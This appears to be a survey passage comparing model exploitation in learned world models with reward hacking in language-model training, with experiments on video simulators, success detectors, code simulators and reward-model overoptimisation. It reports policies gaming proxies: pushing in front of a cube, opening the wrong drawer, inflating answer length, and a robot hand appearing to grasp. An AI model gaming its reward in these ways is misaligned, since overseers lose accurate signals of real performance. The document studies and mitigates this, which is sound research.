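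The most direct evidence of exploitation in WoVR is a plot of imagined and real success during training. Before the refit, imagined success could keep rising while real success lagged behind, and the two agreed better afterward. This failure is milder than the one Kurutach and colleagues saw on Swimmer, where the real return fell. The WoVR curves show inflated returns, but not that the model ranked a worse policy above a better one.

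The gap may also exist because some imagined episodes start partway through the task, which probably makes them easier to finish than the complete tasks in the real evaluation. That could explain a steady gap, but not why the refit narrowed it.

The improvement carried over to physical robots. On three tasks with a Franka arm, average success was 51.1% with imitation only, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. On three other tasks with a less precise arm, it was 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%, respectively. Each task had 30 trials.

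### A robot that moved in front of the cube

Liu and colleagues describe an exploit in a task where a physical robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. The original policy pushed imprecisely. After one round of practice in the video model, the policy instead learned to move in front of the cube, because the model wrongly predicted the result of that motion. The researchers ran this policy on the robot, added the results to the model's training data, and trained a new policy starting from the original one. It moved much more precisely.

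The real success rate on this task rose from 26.7% (8 of 30 trials) to 40.0% (12 of 30) in the first round and 53.3% (16 of 30) in the second. Success increased in the same round in which the policy learned the exploit, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to WoVR from October, still treats false imagined success as the central problem. It divides long tasks into stages, starts imagined episodes from recorded states at the beginning of each stage, and gives each stage its own success reward. If a policy completes each stage 70% of the time, 34% of full episodes reach the fourth stage, and those that do have already run through a long stretch of generated video. Starting episodes at each stage avoids both problems. On a four-stage task of packaging a phone, real success rose from 30% to 75%.

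Zhou and colleagues also found that exploring by adding separate random noise to each action makes the simulated arm jitter, which can make the video model's predictions less accurate. They therefore add the same random shift to every action in a chunk, which varies the motion but keeps it smooth.

### Reducing the reward for unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, a paper from September, try to detect hallucinations during practice. They train another network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame prediction is. To create its training data, they generate videos from recorded actions and compare them with the real videos on four measures: visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The network learns to predict the combined score without seeing the real video. If that score is H, from 0 for reliable to 1 for unreliable, the reward becomes:

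$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

The setting α controls the size of the reduction and is 0.3 in the main experiments. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this reduction can't make an uncertain success score lower than a safe failure. Even if H is 1, a false success earns 0.7, while a correctly identified failure earns 0.

GRPO weakens the reduction further. Suppose a group of eight runs has four genuine successes with H = 0, three failures, and one false success with H = 1. The reduced reward cuts the false success's advantage from 0.77 to 0.24. But the method gives no protection when the false success is the only success in the group, which is when it has the most influence. Its advantage then stays at 2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction exactly.

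On three groups of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 48.7% with imitation only to 63.7%. Most of that came from practising in the video model at all:

| Task group | Imitation only | Practice without the score | Practice with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The third column is a version of WoVR without the refit, so the table doesn't show whether the score would help the complete WoVR system. On the Goal tasks the score lowered the success rate, although raising α to 1 brought that rate to 66.2%. Choosing α that way requires tests in the real environment.

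On a physical robot, average success over two tasks rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. With 20 trials per task, that is an increase from 27 successes to 32, which could easily be due to chance. The version of WoVR tested in the same comparison had 29 successes.

Chen and colleagues also compared the network's scores with human judgements of 50 generated clips. When a hallucinated clip was paired at random with an accurate one, the network scored the hallucinated clip as less reliable 94% of the time. Ranking the clips by image quality alone gave the correct order only 31% of the time, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better. Yet image quality makes up a quarter of the score that the network learns to predict.

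These results are weak evidence about exploitation. Higher real success could mean that the policy exploited fewer errors, or that it learned more from the accurate videos. Comparing imagined and real success with and without the score would help distinguish these explanations. The 50 clips also came from recorded actions, so they don't show how well the network evaluates actions that a policy has learned *because* they score well.

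### Can a policy exploit the success detector?

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested success detectors separately from video models. Robot policies trained in a hand-written physics simulator, so the images showed what happened in the simulator and only the learned reward could be wrong. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One group of policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened, while others trained on Robometer, a large model that estimates from images whether a robot has succeeded.

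| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |

Robometer looked accurate before training. It ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but in most of those failures the robot achieved little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

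A detector can even rank every outcome correctly and still encourage the wrong one. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. If p₀ is how often an outcome occurs at first and r is its reward, the best policy under that penalty produces it with probability:

$$p \propto p_0\, e^{r/\beta}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.5 and the detector gives these scores:

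| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.8 | 20% | 39% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.7 | 15% | 24% |
| Little progress | 0.2 | 65% | 38% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores far above the usual failure, though below success. On a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements Robometer training would make worse. Stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

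The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the original policy.

A detector can also fail more completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgements collected more and more predicted reward on a nut-fitting task but never completed it.

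Luo and colleagues found a fix for the drawer and cube problems. They render each run again with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, then score the new images. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, that drawer appears unmoved, so opening it earns no reward. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. The fix depends on knowing where each object is, so it would be hard to use in a video model that stores only images.

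### Agents that predict compressed states

Like the Doom model, DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent from 2023, predicts compressed states instead of video frames. It has no ensemble of dynamics models and no penalty for uncertainty, but the way it trains limits exploitation. Its imagined rollouts start from states in its real experience and last only 15 steps, with a value function estimating later rewards. The agent also keeps collecting real data and updating its model.

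Dreamer 4 (2025) can't rely on new data in the same way. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes it as learning to play Minecraft inside a video world model trained largely on existing recordings. The policy first imitates the recorded players, and a penalty keeps it close to that behaviour during reinforcement learning. Staying close makes the policy less likely to reach situations where the model is badly wrong, but also makes it harder to find strategies the players didn't use.

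*When the World Model Lies*, a preprint by independent researcher Khassanov (2026), reports a large gap between imagined and real reward for DreamerV3, averaged over five training runs. The task was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal.

| Real steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored real experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
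| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

The agent's return in real tests stayed below 0.05. In a version of the task with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and real reward also stayed below 0.05. That pattern is plausible because a reward predictor that has seen almost no rewards has little data to correct its errors.

The size of the gap is harder to trust. AntMaze normally gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so an accurate predictor should not average 1.50 per step. If the figure is a total over a rollout, dividing it by the average reward of a single real step would greatly exaggerate the ratio. The stored experience also includes runs by older, weaker policies, whereas the imagined reward comes from the current one. The ratio is 50 at both the first and last measurements, so it doesn't appear to grow with optimisation, although the absolute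 gap does.

Khassanov also claims that a fall in one of the model's training measures predicts the gap about 50,000 steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. But that measure falls steadily as the gap rises, and any two steady trends would be strongly correlated. The preprint also claims that three remedies together reduce the gap 14-fold, but that figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

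### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary program. Researchers give the model a description of the task and some sampled transitions, and accept the program if it reproduces the samples. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a planner can exploit a program that passes this test.

One of the tasks closely resembles the maze with the missing wall. A cart on a track can go left for a small reward or right for a large one, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. If the program omits the wall, the planner drives the cart to the right, hits the wall, and keeps making the same plan until the episode ends. With the correct program, it goes left and earns about 17.8 in reward.

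The test misses the wall if no sampled run reaches it. If a random run hits the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r) to the power N. For a test with 40 runs:

| Wall position | Chance that a random run hits the wall | Chance that the test misses it | Planner's real return without the wall in its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.00002% | 0.00001 |
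| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

The planner hit the wall in every episode at every position, no matter how rarely random runs hit it. This is exploitation in both senses, because the program overestimates the return from going right and ranks going right above the better choice.

For the table, Aguilar Martín removed the wall from a correct program by hand. Programs written by language models failed in the same way. On this task and a similar pendulum task, every sample without a collision led to a program that passed the test but lacked the barrier and misled the planner. When the sample did contain collisions, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle covered a region of a plane, such as a disc, they recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts. Newer models might be better at inferring a rule from examples,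 but a sample with no collisions contains no evidence of the wall, so any model would need the task description or a lucky guess to include it.

Code can hide such an error more completely than a smooth model can. Suppose a model's prediction is off by η at some point, and neither the model nor the real system changes faster than a rate L. The model must then be wrong everywhere within a distance of η/(2L). In the cart task, the wall causes an error of 4.2, so with L = 5.77 the error would extend at least 0.36 in every direction, making it easier for random tests to find. But a program can be exact up to the wall and wrong only beyond it.

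*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), an earlier paper on board games, reports a less dramatic failure. One game had a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without the rule passed the test with 100% accuracy and was at least 98% accurate on the positions its planner visited. The planner won 40.4% of 4,800 games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them. This shows that a small error can noticeably lower a planner's win rate, but it isn't clear evidence of exploitation, since a planner without a rule can lose even if its search doesn't favour moves that look good because the rule is missing.

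The same paper suggests a better test, which includes play by a competent planner that has the correct rules. In a small game with hidden information, a faulty program passed a check on 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by such a planner exposed the fault.

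## How close is the parallel with reward hacking?

People who train language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model, which is the policy here, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is fairly accurate on responses like the ones people compared, but optimisation moves the policy towards different ones. The responses may eventually get worse while their scores keep rising, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

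The parts of the two problems correspond closely:

| | Model exploitation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in | Dynamics model | Reward model |
| Training data | Recorded transitions | Human comparisons of responses |
| What the optimiser raises | Imagined return | Proxy score |
| What people want to raise | Real return | Success at the intended goal |

A controller can exploit a hand-written simulator, just as a policy can hack a hand-written reward, so neither problem requires a learned model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

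### A definition based on reversed rankings

Skalse and colleagues fix the environment and a set of policies, then compare two reward functions, R and R′, such as the true reward and its proxy. The two are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which:

$$J_{R}(\pi) > J_{R}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$$

The definition of exploitation by reversed rankings copies this one, with transition models in place of reward functions.

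Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a separate reward for each:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

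A proxy can therefore leave out a room or a difference in value without reversing any ranking, but only if what it leaves out is small enough.

A hackable proxy does not always lead to bad behaviour. In the last row, the robot with the highest proxy score cleans all three rooms, which is also best under the true rewards. The reversal matters only if something stops the robot from cleaning all three, such as a battery that lasts only long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

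*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to actual harm. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement matches the usual case, in which the stand-in is accurate on its training data. The maze failure would also meet a version of this definition if the wandering agent that collected the data sometimes reached the goal, since the policy trained in the model never does.

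### Turning exploitation into hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every exploitable pair of dynamics models yields a hackable pair of reward functions. Suppose π is better than π′ in the real environment but worse in the learned model. The proof stays in the real environment and constructs a new reward:

$$R'(s,a) = F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F is the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The new reward favors whatever π′ does more often than π, so π′ scores higher than π under it, but π still scores higher under the original.

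In the maze, let π′ be the policy that always presses right and π the policy that goes around by the bottom row. The new reward gives 9 for each push against the upper wall and subtracts up to 1 for each move on the bottom route. In the real maze, π′ then scores 82 and π scores about −4.

The reward constructed in the proof reproduces one reversed ranking and need not agree with the learned model about any other policies. Reversing the sign of the original reward would also give a hackable pair, without using the model. So the proof doesn't show that a remedy for reward hacking would also work against exploitation. The more useful connection is that both failures are disagreements between two return functions, which let the paper prove its inevitability theorem for both at once.

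The converse is false. Take two policies, one that always presses left and one that always presses right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every left press and another gives 1 for every right press. The two functions rank the policies in opposite orders. But under either function, a press gets the same reward whatever state it leads to, so no error in the dynamics can reverse the ranking.

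The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that a true reward then always has a safe proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap ranks, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that reverses no rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair ties at once and the proxy is trivial.

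The same conditions don't guarantee a safe but imperfect dynamics model. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, and a reward can be any number, so the proof can change the reward function freely. Transition probabilities can't be negative, must add up to 1, and affect the return in a more complicated way. In practice the missing guarantee may not matter much, because constructing the proof's safe proxy requires the true reward, and a designer who knew the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

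### The true score rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as optimisation continues. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, usually 90,000 pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

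They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

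$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses, and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

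Gao and colleagues' explanation has the same two parts as the example of the thousand plans. If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Such noise therefore can't explain the gold score's fall, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

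The Swimmer policy's true performance in the robotics experiments also fell while its predicted score rose. But reward-model researchers have measured the whole curve much more systematically.

### What newer experiments add

The pattern persists in recent systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rubric rewards, which score a response against a list of criteria. On a medical test unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

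In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 examples, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4 by the end of training. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on preference data. But another simple curve fit about equally well, so the results don't show that this exact formula is correct.

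The true score does not always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. The slow lift in the maze was a similar case. With other kinds of error, the true score can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

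Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but not by a clear rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealised case in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The gain in true quality is at most:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

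Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. They selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training new policies, so the rule still needs to be tested with training and human judges.

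### Ensembles of reward models

As with dynamics models, researchers have tried replacing one reward model with several. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of five reward models in three ways. They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They judged the results with a gold model, and in some experiments they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement.

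In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimisation, while using the plain average led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

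Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using mostly human preference data. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about which response was best, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement.

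The source of the variety mattered. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and counted how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The same distinction may matter for today's video world models. Several simulators fine-tuned from one video generator would probably share many of its errors.

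Even the more varied ensembles did not stop some changes that every member rewarded. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A list isn't necessarily a worse answer, so these figures are clearer evidence of a large shift in style than of a loss of quality. But the shift went far beyond the human preferences, and the members didn't disagree enough to prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

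Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would result from training on what the members' scores have in common. If that common part is unbiased, this is the best policy. Otherwise the shared bias remains, as it does in an ensemble of dynamics models that all predict open floor where there is a wall.

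### Staying close to the original policy

The usual safeguard for language models is a penalty on the KL divergence. With a penalty coefficient of λ, overrating a response by N multiplies its weight in the best policy by e^(N/λ), the same exponential rule as in the cabinet-drawer example. If N = 1, that factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 but 148 at λ = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this factor determines how much true reward the policy loses by training on the proxy.

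The penalty does not depend on where the reward model is reliable. Two changes that move the policy equally far receive the same penalty, even if the comparisons strongly support one and barely cover the other. The penalty is therefore more like Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the recorded players' behavior than like MOPO's penalty for uncertainty.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. The gold score at any given distance from the original policy was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

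Stopping early works only if someone knows when to stop. In the *Rubric Dropout* medical test, stopping near step 240 would have kept the best policy, but the proxy score was still rising then. Similarly, Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature in the Doom experiment only by running the real game. Language-model researchers need a more trustworthy judge, which in most of these experiments is another model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models showed less reward hacking than an independent one.

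### Collecting new labels

New comparisons can correct a reward model in the same way that new transitions correct a dynamics model. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of dividing the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same at every stage, the final gold score rises by:

$$\beta d \log k$$

Going from one stage to two brings the same improvement as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each further gain requires twice as much labelling. Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the waste from ordinary noise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents the diminishing gains as something Gao and colleagues' analysis revealed, but they calculated them from simplifying assumptions and did not run the experiment.

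*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a proxy reward model using scores from an expert model. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 training steps. Much the same cycle occurred in Swimmer. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up much better than one that learned from scores alone, so new data may help more if each label contains more information.

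### What happens outside training

The parallel weakens once the policy leaves training. A policy that exploits a dynamics model loses its high score as soon as it acts in the real environment, but one that hacks a reward model keeps its high proxy score because it really does produce the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The score doesn't reveal the problem, so someone has to compare the behaviour with what they wanted.

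That comparison can also be wrong. A sensor can record that a wall stopped a robot, even if no one understands why, but no sensor records whether an answer was what a person needed. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between a reward model and its labels, which they measured, from the gap between those labels and what people intend, which their experiments leave out. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. More labels from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same behavior.

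This difference is one of degree. Some goals have clear tests, such as whether a drawer has opened or a proof is valid, and some dynamics errors are too dangerous to test for, such as a wrong prediction about how a patient will respond to a drug. But a prediction about dynamics can at least in principle be checked against what happens, while people may disagree about the goal or not know it in advance.

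Compounding error also has no counterpart in a reward model that scores a finished response, because the model never takes its own score as input. Ordinary language-model training has no dynamics to learn, since the next state is just the text so far plus the next word. Short rollouts serve to limit compounding error, so they have no direct equivalent in such training.

Model exploitation and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Kurutach and colleagues gave the Swimmer policy the correct reward formula, and it still exploited errors in the learned dynamics. The *CriticHack* experiments involved no learned dynamics, yet the learned reward still led robots to the wrong drawer. A perfect simulator would prevent model exploitation but would not fix a wrong reward. It could make the wrong reward easier to hack, because every trick the policy discovered in training would also work in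 reality.
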